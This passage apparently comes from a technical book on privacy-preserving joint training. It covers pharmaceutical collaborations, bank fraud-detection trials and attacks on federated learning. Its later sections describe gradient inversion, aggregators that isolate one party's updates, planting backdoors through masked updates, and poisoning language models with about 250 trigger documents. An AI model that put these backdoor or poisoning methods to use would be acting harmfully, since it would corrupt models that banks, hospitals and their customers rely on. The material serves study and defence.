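The first measure combines precision, the share of compounds flagged as active that are active, with recall, the share of active compounds that the model flags. If a company's own model scored 0.60 out of 1, it would be 0.40 short of a perfect score. Closing 4 per cent of that gap would add 0.016, so the joint model would score 0.616. Conformal efficiency is roughly the share of compounds for which the model gives a single answer at a set level of confidence. It showed the largest gain, which makes sense because the nine other libraries contain kinds of molecule that a company has never tested.

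All ten companies benefited. The project's results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), found markedly larger gains for assays on safety and on how the body absorbs and breaks down a compound. Companies run broadly similar tests for these, so they probably have more to learn from each other. More data kept improving the models, but by less and less, as expected when each company already has a large library of its own.

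These gains are small, but they were also fairly cheap. The $1.189 million paid for 219 training runs in the third year, about $5,400 a run and $119,000 per company. That figure excludes the cost of the staff who prepared the data and of three years of software development. A new drug costs billions of euros, and around 90 per cent of candidates that reach clinical trials fail, so even slightly better choices early on could repay the cost many times. The published results cover only prediction scores and do not show that any company found a drug sooner.

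A run usually needed about 20 passes over the data. One pass took between 1.7 and 12.9 hours, so a run lasted from a day and a half to almost eleven days. Each pass had 50 or 80 batches, so a batch took between two and ten minutes. The main bottlenecks were communication and memory. Choosing the training settings was much easier than it is under full encryption, because each company could test the joint model on its own readable data. The partners first trained on 60 per cent of the data and compared settings on another 20 per cent. They then retrained with the best settings on 80 per cent and measured the results on the rest. Finally they trained on all the data, which presumably gave the best models but left no data for testing them.

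### Running a platform for ten rivals

The platform ran on Amazon's cloud. Each drug company stored its data and did its share of the training in its own account, and cut off the account's internet access before uploading anything. Owkin ran a shared account that combined the updates, and Kubermatic, a software company, ran another that handled code versions, encryption keys and cost reports. Rules in the software determined who could use which data and models. Each company's data were readable inside its own account, so the masks gave no protection against Amazon, whose machines ran all twelve accounts.

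The masks also protect nobody if the software that applies them secretly sends a copy of the data elsewhere. The companies therefore hired a security firm, Cirosec, to audit the whole platform. Each company's experts then reviewed the findings and the code, and all ten companies signed off before training began. After that, at least three drug companies had to review every change to the code before it went live. This was a strong arrangement because the reviewers were competitors with good reason to look for a back door. However, it covered only the software. Nobody outside a company could check the data it fed in, a problem that cryptographic audits of training try to solve.

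Strict separation made the work slower. Only one designated person at each company could access its part of the platform, so Owkin's engineers had to fix faults there by giving instructions remotely. The group planned runs around working hours in different time zones, and a mistake at one company could mean extra work for the other nine.

### Scoring contributions that nobody can see

Partners who sell a joint model need a way to divide the money, and each partner's fair share presumably depends on how much its data improved the model. Secure aggregation makes this hard to measure because it hides individual contributions.

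The standard answer in economics is the Shapley value. Imagine the companies joining one at a time, and record how much the model improves as each arrives. A company's Shapley value is its average improvement over all the possible orders of arrival:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(those before i, and i) − v(those before i)],

where v is the score of a model trained by the companies listed.

For example, suppose Companies A and B have nearly the same data. A model trained on either one's data scores 10 points, and a model trained on both scores 12. Company C's data are different and add 4 points whichever other companies take part. A adds 10 points if it joins before B and only 2 if it joins after, so on average it adds 6. B also gets 6 and C gets 4, for a total of 16, which is the score of the model all three train together.

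The exact scoring method trains a separate model for every possible group of companies, which means seven models for three companies and 1,023 for ten. Each run costs about $5,400, or less for small groups, so scoring one model this way would cost MELLODDY a few million dollars. Most approximations require access to each company's data or gradients. The exact method also creates a privacy problem because it compares models trained with and without one company, the same comparison that exposes a company's compounds when it leaves the project.

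Oldenhof and colleagues call private scoring a largely unexplored field. Under one proposal, the companies would compute their own scores, but they would need some cryptographic proof that they had done so honestly. MELLODDY did not need scores because each company kept its own improved model. A group that wants to sell its model, or pay hospitals for contributing data, would first have to solve the problem of private scoring.

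### Five companies and OpenFold3

The next big collaboration among drug companies had a harder prediction task and started with less data. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so chemists want to know the three-dimensional shape of the two together. Co-folding models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold3 predict this shape. OpenFold3, from a group led by Mohammed AlQuraishi at Columbia University, is an open reconstruction of AlphaFold3 that companies may use commercially.

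These models learn mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 240,000 structures. Only about 10,600 of them contain an approved or experimental drug, according to *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* by Apheris, a Berlin company that runs joint training for a group of nine drug companies. AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda used its platform to fine-tune OpenFold3 on 20,167 of their own structures, which roughly tripled the drug-related data available for training. Johnson & Johnson had already taken part in MELLODDY through its subsidiary Janssen.

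Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes the run. Each company trained its own copy of the model on 16 GPUs inside its own systems. After every ten steps, it sent its model changes for averaging and received the new common model. The companies' 80 GPUs ran for about a month, and the finished model was ready less than ten weeks after the first joint training run, not counting the earlier work of preparing the data and getting each company's security approval. Every company had to finish a round before the next could start, so the others had to wait for the slowest. In Apheris' example, a delay of 24 seconds per round adds up to 40 minutes over 100 rounds.

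According to *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), the hardest part was making the data match, because the companies used different file formats, names and annotations. As in MELLODDY, the companies agreed on a common standard and each checked its own data against it. When they disagreed, they could not look at the structures together, so they discussed the problem and ran tests at every site.

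The companies set aside 1,056 structures for testing, chosen from projects that were unlikely to appear in anyone else's training data. The table gives the percentage of test structures that each model got right on two measures. The first requires a score of at least 0.8 out of 1 for how well the distances between neighbouring atoms match the real ones at the interface, where protein and drug touch. The second requires the drug molecule to be within 2 ångströms of its true position on average, a little more than the length of a typical chemical bond.

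| Model | Good interface (%) | Correct position (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 before fine-tuning | 35.6 | 28.9 |
| Boltz-2, the best public model tested | 40.9 | 36.5 |
| OpenFold3 after joint fine-tuning | 52.1 | 46.8 |

The joint model also predicted how proteins attach to each other better than public models did, although nobody had trained it for that task. It produced good interfaces for 62.6 per cent of 443 test structures, compared with around 40 per cent for public models.

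The joint model's improvement fairly clearly came from the private data. The team also fine-tuned OpenFold3 using only public structures released up to November 2025, and NetEase (网易) reports that this version did clearly worse than the joint model. Even the joint model misplaces more than half of the drug molecules. Public models place over 75 per cent correctly on a standard public benchmark, so the companies' own projects are evidently much harder.

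On MELLODDY's scale, these gains would be about 25 per cent of the possible improvement, compared with 4 per cent for MELLODDY's classification models. But MELLODDY compared its joint models with what each company could do alone, whereas the table compares the joint model with a public model that hadn't been trained on private data. Apheris says the joint model also beat every model that a single company fine-tuned on its own data, but its summary doesn't give the margin, which is what a company gains by cooperating.

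There are still good reasons to expect a larger gain this time. A company with 4,000 structures has much more to gain from another 16,000 than a company with millions of tested compounds has from a few million more. The companies were also all training the same task, since every structure is a set of atoms in space, and did not need private heads. NetEase also cites better base models and training methods.

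So far the evidence comes from the participants, who have not tested the model on public benchmarks or against the newest systems. Gabriele Corso, who heads the company behind Boltz-2, told reporters that the result was plausible because his company had seen clear improvements when it fine-tuned its own model on drug companies' private data.

### Whether Apheris could see the updates

In its descriptions of the OpenFold3 run, Apheris does not say whether the companies masked their updates. It says that only model parameters left each company and that these were combined "in a privacy-preserving manner". That phrase could mean secure aggregation or added noise, or just that no structures were pooled. *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* (Science News, October 2025) reports that Apheris itself combines the locally trained models and sends the result back.

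Without masks, Apheris could subtract the model it sent out from the one each company returned and obtain that company's update. MELLODDY's attackers used such updates to identify compounds more than 90 per cent of the time. That figure does not carry over directly, because OpenFold3 is a very different model and each update mixes ten steps of eight batches, which makes any one structure harder to pick out. But the companies would be relying on Apheris' contract and security, whereas MELLODDY's partners could rely on masks that Owkin could not remove.

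The team attacked the finished model, trying to reconstruct training data and to work out whether particular records had been used in training. It found no usable leak. These tests cover what a company could learn from the model it receives, but not what the aggregator could learn during training.

The researchers also argue that membership inference would be of little use here, because an attacker needs a compound's complete three-dimensional structure from experiments to check whether it was in the training data, and so would only be confirming what it already knows. This requirement does make attacks harder, but an attacker who has the structure could still learn that a competitor has it too, which MELLODDY's risk analysis treated as the most damaging thing a rival could find out.

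Apheris let a company join a training cycle only if its systems were ready; otherwise, the company waited for the next one. This kept training on schedule, but if a company joined alone, the others could compare the models from before and after it joined, a situation that MELLODDY's group rule would prevent. Apheris does not say whether this happened or whether its contracts address it.

### Who owns the result

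The companies in a project own the resulting model, and contracts separate what each brought in from what they made together. Every participant receives the same model, so nobody has to score contributions. Apheris notes that the tool won't be open to academics, so outside researchers can't check the training data or the model and have to rely on the participants' own tests.

A second project, AISB Bind, brings AstraZeneca together with AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson to predict how strongly a compound binds to a protein. It combines structures with measurements of binding strength and screening results, the kind of data that MELLODDY used.

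Other projects share data or models on different terms. Since September 2025 Eli Lilly has let small biotechnology companies use 18 models that it trained on its own data, free of charge, if they contribute data in return. OpenBind, which the British government funds, avoids the secrecy problem by making new data. It aims to produce and publish more than 500,000 structures of proteins with drug-like molecules within five years, about 25 times as many as the five companies contributed in secret. It released its first batch in August 2026.

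## Fraud-detection trials among banks

A single fraud often runs through several banks, which gives them a reason to train models jointly. According to the 2024 survey *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence*, the data needed to establish a criminal pattern are often spread across several organisations, and privacy rules prevent large-scale matching between them.

### A payment through four banks

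Suppose a scammer persuades a customer of Bank A to send €9,000 to an account at Bank B. The money moves on to Bank C and then to Bank D, where somebody withdraws it in cash.

| Bank | What its own records show | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A | A customer sends €9,000 to a new payee | She is buying a used car |
| B | €9,000 arrives and €8,700 leaves within the hour | The seller is paying a builder |
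| C | €8,700 arrives and €8,400 leaves within the hour | The builder is paying a subcontractor |
| D | €8,400 arrives and the holder withdraws it | The subcontractor pays wages in cash |

Bank B could flag every account that passes money on this quickly. Suppose it flags 1,000 accounts a month and criminals control 10 of them, so 99% of the flags are wrong. Suppose also that one in 1,000 accounts at Bank C passes money on just as quickly, and that the criminals' accounts at Bank B always pay into such accounts. An innocent account at Bank B would do so by chance about one time in 1,000. If Bank B could find out whether each receiving account also passes money straight on, it could cut its flags from 1,000 to about 11, of which 10 would be right.

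Averaging model updates, as the drug companies did, would teach Bank B's model about kinds of fraud that other banks have met, but Bank B would still apply the model only to its own records. To use what Bank C knows about the receiving account, Bank B needs input from Bank C every time it checks a payment.

Swift, the member-owned cooperative that carries the payment messages, links more than 11,500 banks and other organisations. If all three transfers go through its network, it sees the amount, currency and time of each, but it does not hold the accounts. Each bank knows who holds its accounts and which ones its staff have already marked as suspicious. The data are therefore partitioned vertically between Swift and the banks, and horizontally among the banks.

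### The UK–US prize challenge

In July 2022 the British and American governments launched a competition for joint training systems, with a combined prize pool of $1.6 million. One track dealt with this payment problem and the other with forecasting pandemics. Swift created the synthetic payment data with BNY Mellon, Deutsche Bank and the company MOSTLY AI, according to UKRI's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenges winners*. The training set had about four million payments among fifty institutions over roughly a month. The banks' data covered about 500,000 accounts, each with a name, an address and a code for any problem the bank had noted. Roughly one payment in 800 or 900 was anomalous, and the network held the labels identifying these.

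*HybridFL* (Khan, ten Thij and colleagues, 2026) later used Swift's data, without encryption, to measure how much the banks' fields add to fraud detection. For each payment, the payment network turns its own fields into a list of 64 numbers. The sending bank does the same with its fields for the payer's account, and the receiving bank with its fields for the payee's. The network joins the three lists, predicts whether the payment is fraudulent and compares the prediction with the label. It then sends each bank the gradient for that bank's list, which the bank uses to adjust its part of the model. From time to time the banks average their parts, which keeps one bank's numbers comparable with another's.

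| Training data | Frauds caught (%) | Flagged payments that were frauds (%) | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's fields only | 19 | 100 | 0.65 |
| Network and ten banks, trained jointly | 75 | 92 | 0.78 |
| Everything pooled | 82 | 100 | 0.84 |

At the fraud rate in the training data, a million payments would include about 1,100 frauds. The network alone would catch about 210 of them. The joint model would catch about 830, with some 70 false alarms. These figures use one fixed cut-off. The network could catch more alone if it accepted more false alarms, so the last column is the fairer comparison.

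The network receives the banks' lists of numbers unprotected, and Khan and colleagues leave protecting them for later work. The competition required teams to protect what the banks contributed. Qi reports in *Meet the Final Winners of the U.S. PETs Prize Challenge* that all the top American teams used differential privacy and most also used cryptography.

### How the winning designs hid the flags

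Visa's research group noticed that the flag was the only thing the banks knew that the network didn't, and that it could be reduced to normal or abnormal. Its entry won a special prize, and Arora, Beams and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving Financial Anomaly Detection via Federated Learning & Multi-Party Computation*, published the method. The network computes the model update twice, as u₀ in case the account is normal and as u₁ in case it is abnormal. The network, the bank and an aggregator then use MPC to obtain, in effect,

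update = u₀ + f × (u₁ − u₀),

where f is the bank's secret flag, 0 or 1. If u₀ is 0.2 and u₁ is −0.7, a flag of 1 gives −0.7. The aggregator adds noise so that the network can't recognise which of its two updates came back. This is far cheaper than SecureML's approach, because nearly all the training runs on readable data and only the choice between two results needs cryptography. At prediction time the network again computes both answers, and a protocol with the bank selects one.

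Starlit, from the software firm Privitar, University College London and Cardiff University, shared first place in Britain. *Starlit* (Abadi, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) describes two additions to the network's data. The first is whether the network and the bank hold the same name and address for an account, which they check by matching records without revealing the rest. The second is the bank's flag, which the bank sends, with added noise and under a random identifier, to an outside collector that doesn't know whose it is. The system then builds decision trees from the combined data, with the gradients encrypted.

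The noise reverses each flag with probability 1 / (1 + e^ε). If one account in 1,000 is flagged, setting ε to 3 would add about 47 false flags for every genuine one, making the flags nearly worthless. Abadi and colleagues therefore chose ε = 10, which reverses about one flag in 22,000 and hides almost nothing. Customers are protected mainly because the collector can't link an identifier to a customer, and this protection fails if the collector colludes with the network.

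Cambridge, the other British winner, used masks that cancel out in the total, like MELLODDY's. The first layer of a neural network computes weighted sums of all the fields. Each organisation can add up its own portion and mask the result, so the aggregator learns only the total. A bank that doesn't hold the account sends a masked zero, so the aggregator can't tell which bank does. Members of the team (Qiu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) report in *Efficient Vertical Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* that the method is 910 to 38,000 times faster than homomorphic encryption, though they tested it on marketing, census and advertising data. Abadi and colleagues object that one missing message spoils the total and that every pair of banks needs its own key, which would mean about 66 million keys for 11,500 organisations.

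The American winners relied less on cryptography during training. The first-placed team, from Rutgers University, had banks encode useful features of their accounts. The network then added these features to its own data and trained the model alone. The second-placed team extracted features under encryption and then trained with differential privacy. IBM Research won a prize for an early proposal. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning over Vertically and Horizontally Partitioned Data* (Kadhe, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) combines fully homomorphic encryption, MPC and differential privacy, a heavier design than the others.

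The loss of accuracy was mostly small. The Rutgers team reported no significant drop. In *A Privacy-Preserving Hybrid Federated Learning Framework for Financial Crime Detection*, the third-placed team, Zhang, Drew and colleagues (2023), scored 0.70 with pooled data and 0.68 with noise. But when they divided the accounts among 50 or more banks and averaged the banks' models only once, the score fell to 0.53. In a test with 100 banks, averaging at least every five passes over the data brought it back to 0.70. Scores from different teams are hard to compare because they depend heavily on settings. For example, Starlit's score rose from 0.47 to 0.65 when Abadi and colleagues allowed slightly deeper trees.

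### What the attackers found

In February 2023 independent "red teams" had two and a half weeks to attack the finalists' systems, with full access to the code. The winning red team in the US contest, from ETH Zurich, concentrated on the flags. According to NIST's *US-UK PETs Prize Challenge*, its attacks revealed with near-perfect accuracy whether an account had a flag, and they worked on more than one design. This was a serious failure because the systems were meant to keep the flags secret.

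Dekoninck and Dimitrov (2023) report in *The Role of Red Teaming in PETs* that the red team significantly compromised every system it evaluated. Many designs were already flawed because their makers had misunderstood the requirements or how the parties would interact. A non-disclosure agreement prevents the team from naming the entries or explaining the attacks, so a bank that wants to reuse a winning design can't find out from the team whether that design leaked data.

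In the design by Zhang and colleagues, information about banks' flags could leak to the network. The bank encrypts a flag's encoded form for transmission, but the network decrypts it on arrival. A flag has only twelve possible values, so its encoded form has at most twelve, and the network could probably work out from their frequencies which one means "normal". The network adds noise before training, but only after decrypting the encoded flags, so the noise doesn't hide them from the network.

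Resilience to the attacks decided the final ranking, according to the UK government's *At Summit for Democracy, the United Kingdom and the United States Announce*. A prize-winning entry therefore resisted the attacks better than its rivals, but may still have been broken.

### Swift's trials with banks

Swift later ran its own experiments. Dave and Santhanagopalan (2024), of Google Cloud, announced a test environment with synthetic data for the first half of 2025. PYMNTS's *Google Cloud and Swift Partner on AI Model Training* lists its main parts as a server that coordinates the banks, software at each bank that trains on local data, and secure aggregation of the results. Rhino Health, which makes federated learning software, was to supply the platform, and the consultancy Capgemini was to install it.

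In September 2025, Swift (2025) reported results from trials with 13 financial institutions, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo. In one experiment, banks checked with each other in real time whether an account was under suspicion. In the other, a model trained at each institution in turn on ten million artificial transactions was twice as good at finding known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. Swift's announcement doesn't give the detection rate for the single-institution model, so the doubling could be from 10 to 20 per cent or from 45 to 90. It also doesn't give a false-alarm rate, which matters because a model can always catch more fraud by flagging more payments.

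None of these trials ran on live payments. Swift said it would recruit more institutions before beginning a second phase with real transaction data. J.P. Morgan and BNY have run a separate proof of concept, described in BNY's *Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Financial Transactions through Decentralized AI*. Research published in 2026 is still at the proof-of-concept stage. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026) reports mean F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.903 for joint training, 0.643 for models trained locally and 0.925 for pooled data. Performance fell moderately with differential privacy at an ε just below 10. An ε that high gives a weak privacy guarantee, as Starlit's flags showed.

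Artificial data are a particular weakness in fraud research. Criminals change their methods once banks start to catch them, and a data generator can only produce the patterns its makers thought of. Labels in real data are also less reliable than those in artificial data, because banks never discover some frauds and wrongly suspect some honest customers.

### Whether banks may do this at all

Banks owe their customers secrecy, by contract and in many countries by statute. They usually need specific permission to tell another bank that a customer looks suspicious, and this tends to come from anti-money-laundering law. In the United States, section 314(b) of the Patriot Act lets registered financial institutions share information about possible money laundering or terrorist financing, and shields them from liability for doing so. Singapore also changed its law before introducing data sharing.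 *AI versus AI in Financial Crimes and Detection* (2024) notes that six banks and the country's financial regulator announced a data-sharing arrangement in 2024, after a bill was introduced in 2023.

In July 2020 five Dutch banks, including ING, ABN AMRO and Rabobank, set up a company, Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL), to look for money laundering across their combined transactions. The law did not yet permit this, but Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020) records that the founders expected an amendment that would. The government drafted a bill that would have allowed joint monitoring, as Loyens & Loeff's *The EU AML package and implications for the Dutch Draft Action Plan* explains. But the Dutch data protection authority called the approach a "banking dragnet", according to PONT Data & Privacy's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak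 Nederlandse banken* (2024).

The EU then adopted an anti-money-laundering regulation that allows joint investigations only under strict conditions. Mondaq's *Joint Approach to Money Laundering by Dutch Banks Under Fire* reports that TMNL's way of working had no legal basis under it. In July 2024 the banks decided to wind down the operation and look for a model that would comply (The Paypers, *TMNL adapts its operations to the AMLR*, 2024; O'Donoghue, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*, 2024).

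Encryption alone would probably not have saved TMNL, because the objection was to banks jointly monitoring everyone's payments, which they would still be doing with encrypted data. Encryption could, however, help persuade a legislator that such monitoring is proportionate. The new regulation, which applies from July 2027, provides for "partnerships for information sharing". These leave more room for cooperation than the old Dutch law did, according to Projective Group's *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025).

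Competition law also applies, because the banks are rivals. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and exchanging commercially sensitive information can count as one. Hiding each bank's data and model updates reduces this risk, since no bank learns a rival's customers or prices, but it doesn't control how the banks use the finished model. If they all used it with the same cut-off, a person it flagged could lose access to every bank at once, which would look much like a collective refusal to serve her.

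### When the model flags an innocent customer

Suppose Bank C has flagged an honest customer by mistake. A customer of Bank A tries to pay her, the joint model gives the payment a high fraud score, and Bank A blocks it. Bank A can't see the flag because the encryption is meant to hide it, and Bank C doesn't know that its flag stopped a payment elsewhere. The network has the score but not the reason for it. If Bank A has reported a suspicion to the authorities, the law usually forbids it from telling the people concerned.

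Spelling differences can also cause errors, because Starlit compares account number, name, street and city as one exact string. "Main St" in the network's records and "Main Street" in the bank's count as a discrepancy unless somebody standardises the addresses first. A recent house move could cause the same problem.

The bank that blocks the payment is the obvious one to hold responsible, because it made the decision and usually has a contract with the person affected. The EU regulation supports this for information-sharing partnerships, since it bars a bank from making a decision that affects a customer based on another member's information without assessing that information itself. (The EU's AI Act adds little, because it treats credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud.) But Bank A can't assess a flag it isn't allowed to read. It could investigate using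 its own records, but these show only a customer sending money to a new payee. Otherwise the banks would have to agree in advance that the bank that set a flag must disclose and explain it in a dispute, and correct it if it was wrong.

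## Attacks by dishonest servers and partners

Attacks on joint training usually exploit something the cipher's users assumed, without breaking the cipher itself. Many entries in the banks' prize challenge had this kind of flaw. AI systems that search for weaknesses have found the same pattern. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, August 2026) reported failures in eight published cryptographic constructions, including an e-voting protocol. All of the failures were in the layer built on the mathematical assumption, not in the assumption itself.

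### Rebuilding records from an update

Federated learning without masks protects data only if the updates reveal little about it, but for some neural network layers, anyone who sees an update can recover the input by division. Suppose a layer multiplies a patient's age x by a parameter w and adds a parameter b. If g is how fast the loss changes with the layer's output, the gradient is g × x for w and g for b. For a patient aged 63 with g = 0.02, the update contains 1.26 and 0.02, and 1.26 / 0.02 = 63. Combining patients in a batch can obscure their ages. If the batch also includes a patient aged 41 with g = −0.01, the sums are 0.85 and 0.01, and their ratio is 85, which is neither patient's age.

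Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* that an attacker can reconstruct training images from a model update, even when the update is averaged over a small batch. The attack starts from random images, calculates the update they would cause, and adjusts them until that update matches the real one. It recovered images almost pixel for pixel from batches of up to eight. Adding enough noise to stop the attack cut the model's accuracy from 76 to 45 per cent.

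Later attacks handled larger networks, but Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) showed in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that the strongest ones assumed the attacker knew the labels and certain statistics of the batch. Reconstructions were much worse without this information. Fully reconstructing a large batch is therefore hard. Checking whether a suspected record was in the training data is much easier, and MELLODDY's membership tests did so with a 90 per cent success rate.

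The defence is secure aggregation, which has fairly low overhead. In Google's 2017 protocol, 1,024 phones with updates of about a million entries sent 73 per cent more data than without protection.

### An aggregator that changes the model

Secure aggregation doesn't hide a party's update if all the other updates in the total are zero. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2022) showed how a malicious aggregator can cause this. In the MELLODDY example, the three companies' values for one entry were 12, −5 and 20. The aggregator could send Companies B and C altered copies of the model in which this entry has no effect on the output, so their gradients for it are zero. The masks still cancel, and the total is 12, which is Company A's value. Adding more companies doesn't help, because the aggregator can send altered models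 to all of them except its target.

One proposed defence is for each party to mix a fingerprint of the model it received into the random numbers that produce its masks. If parties received different copies, their masks don't cancel, and the aggregator gets a meaningless total. Each party computes only one fingerprint per round, which takes almost no computation.

The fingerprint does not help if everyone receives the same altered model. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) adds a small module that makes many records in a batch affect separate parts of the update, which undoes the blurring and yields exact copies of the data. A party that inspects the model could notice the module. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) confirmed that principled checks catch all the earlier attacks of this type. It also introduced a manipulated model that those checks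 miss, which recovered images from batches of up to 512 under secure aggregation.

It is safer for the parties, rather than the aggregator, to hold the model. They can agree on a starting model and apply each total to it themselves. MELLODDY's common mask should also have helped, because an aggregator that can't read the totals doesn't know the current model and can't tailor changes to it. The aggregator could still have corrupted a total without being able to read it, and a single company could have given it the mask.

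An aggregator can also fill a round with invented participants and subtract their updates, which it knows, to isolate a real participant's update. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) uses this attack. The invented participants add no noise, so if the privacy guarantee depends on everyone adding a small share, the real participant's data have far too little noise to protect them. This is a serious risk among millions of phones, but ten companies that know each other's keys can rule it out.

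### A partner that plants a hidden behaviour

Masks hide a dishonest party's update as well as an honest one's, so they can also hide an attempt to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. In *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues made an image model classify cars with certain features, such as racing stripes, as birds, while it handled other images normally. One attacker taking part in a single round was enough to make the backdoor work every time immediately afterwards. In a test of next-word prediction with 80,000 participants, an attacker who controlled eight of them could make the backdoor work half the time.

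The attacker exaggerates its update to offset the averaging. Suppose ten banks average their updates, nine of them send values close to 0 for some parameter, and the tenth wants to move it by 0.4. It sends 4, and the average is about 0.4. The 4 would stand out among the individual updates, but secure aggregation hides them. A corrupt employee at one bank could use such a backdoor to make the joint fraud model ignore payments with a certain pattern. The other banks would not notice when they tested the model, because their test payments would not contain the pattern.

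The usual defence is to limit each update's length, or norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With a limit of 1, the tenth bank could move the parameter by at most 0.1 per round. Since nobody can see the updates, each party attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that its hidden update is within the limit without revealing anything else about it.

*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) adds such proofs to secure aggregation for about a tenth more traffic. A party needs up to 80 seconds of computation for an update of 250,000 entries. At that rate, each round would take under a minute for VeilTune's adapter of 130,000 parameters, but about a month for a model with 8 billion. The proofs are therefore practical for small models and adapters, but not yet for training a large language model in full.

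An update can stay within a limit on length and still come from dishonest data. In the example, the dishonest bank can send 1 in each of four rounds instead of 4 in one, and it succeeds unless the others' data push the parameter back. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) used rare inputs, such as aircraft in one airline's colours, that hardly appear in anyone else's data. The other parties' data therefore didn't push back against the backdoor, which survived limits on length and several other defences. Tightening the limit also penalises honest parties whose updates differ because their data are unusual, such as a hospital that treats a rare disease.

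Poisoning a large model can take no more documents than poisoning a small one. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted a backdoor with about 250 documents, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but a partner that contributes millions of documents could easily hide 250 among them. If the whole training runs on encrypted data, as in SecureML, there are no individual updates to check, so the parties must check that the records are sound before encrypting them.

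### What the finished model gives away

Even when parties protect every update, they share the final model and assume that it reveals only general patterns. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Their attack identified 8.4 per cent of the training images while wrongly flagging only 0.1 per cent of the others. If half the images an attacker tried were in the training data, about 99 per cent of those flagged would be training images. Most records are fairly well protected but a minority are almost completely exposed, so an average success rate is a poor measure of the risk to a patient with an unusual record.

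The same kind of attack works less well on large language models, which are trained on each record only a few times. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained models of up to a billion parameters on over 20 billion tokens. In practical settings, the attack ranked a training text above an unseen one less than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Fine-tuning on a small private dataset is riskier, because the model is trained on each record many times.

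Attackers can sometimes extract the training text itself. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered over 10,000 passages of ChatGPT's training data with $200 of queries (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 2023). Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues extracted nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Training data contains many copies of famous books but normally only one copy of a patient's letter, so a hospital that removes duplicates faces less danger than these results suggest.

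Differential privacy limits all of these attacks but lowers accuracy. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) reports 81.4 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, up from a previous best of 71.7 per cent. Similar networks trained without noise exceed 95 per cent, and the private training took far more computation than ordinary training.

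Google trained VaultGemma (2025), a language model with a billion parameters, with noise added throughout to reach a privacy guarantee of ε = 2. Google found no detectable memorisation, but judged the model about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. A patient whose history fills fifty sequences would have much weaker protection, so parties have to decide whose contribution the noise should hide before they compare values of ε.

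### Decrypted results that reveal the key

Li and Micciancio showed in 2021 that the noise CKKS leaves in a decrypted result can reveal the key. In the toy version, the ciphertext (41,236, 63,251) decrypted to 2,503, of which 3 was noise. Decryption multiplies the first number by the key and adds the second, so anyone who has both the ciphertext and the exact result knows that

41,236 × key = 2,503 − 63,251 = 39,252 (modulo 100,000).

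Only four keys satisfy this equation, and one of them is the true key, 857. Someone who learned only the rounded answer, 2.5, would not know the noise and so could not write the equation.

The attacker follows the protocol and needs only to see a ciphertext and its decrypted result. In the cancer study's setup, the computing party holds everyone's encrypted records. If it also received exact results, it could work out the complete shared key and read every record, even if a hospital refused to decrypt.

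The fix is to add fresh noise to a result before sharing it. Stehlé's rule, in *CPA-D insecurity of exact FHE schemes*, is to bound the error for all possible inputs, then add noise at least 2^(λ/2) times larger, where λ is the security level in bits. For the usual λ of 128, the factor is 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. The message must be scaled up to stay above that noise, which adds about 19 decimal digits to the scale and means larger ciphertexts or fewer levels for the calculation. By the same rule, the cancer study's millionfold noise, roughly 2²⁰, corresponds to a λ of only 40. Cryptographers often accept 40 for this kind of protection because extra computing power doesn't weaken it.

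The later dispute concerns how to estimate the error. Worst-case bounds are often so large that they make the scheme impractical, so software libraries used typical errors instead. Guo, Nabokov and colleagues, in *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures*, attacked this shortcut in OpenFHE, a widely used library. When a server adds 10,000 separately encrypted numbers, their errors partly cancel and the total error grows about 100-fold. When it adds one ciphertext to itself 10,000 times, nothing cancels and the error grows 10,000-fold. Noise chosen for the first calculation is 100 times too small for the second. Guo and colleagues recovered the key from a single shared result.

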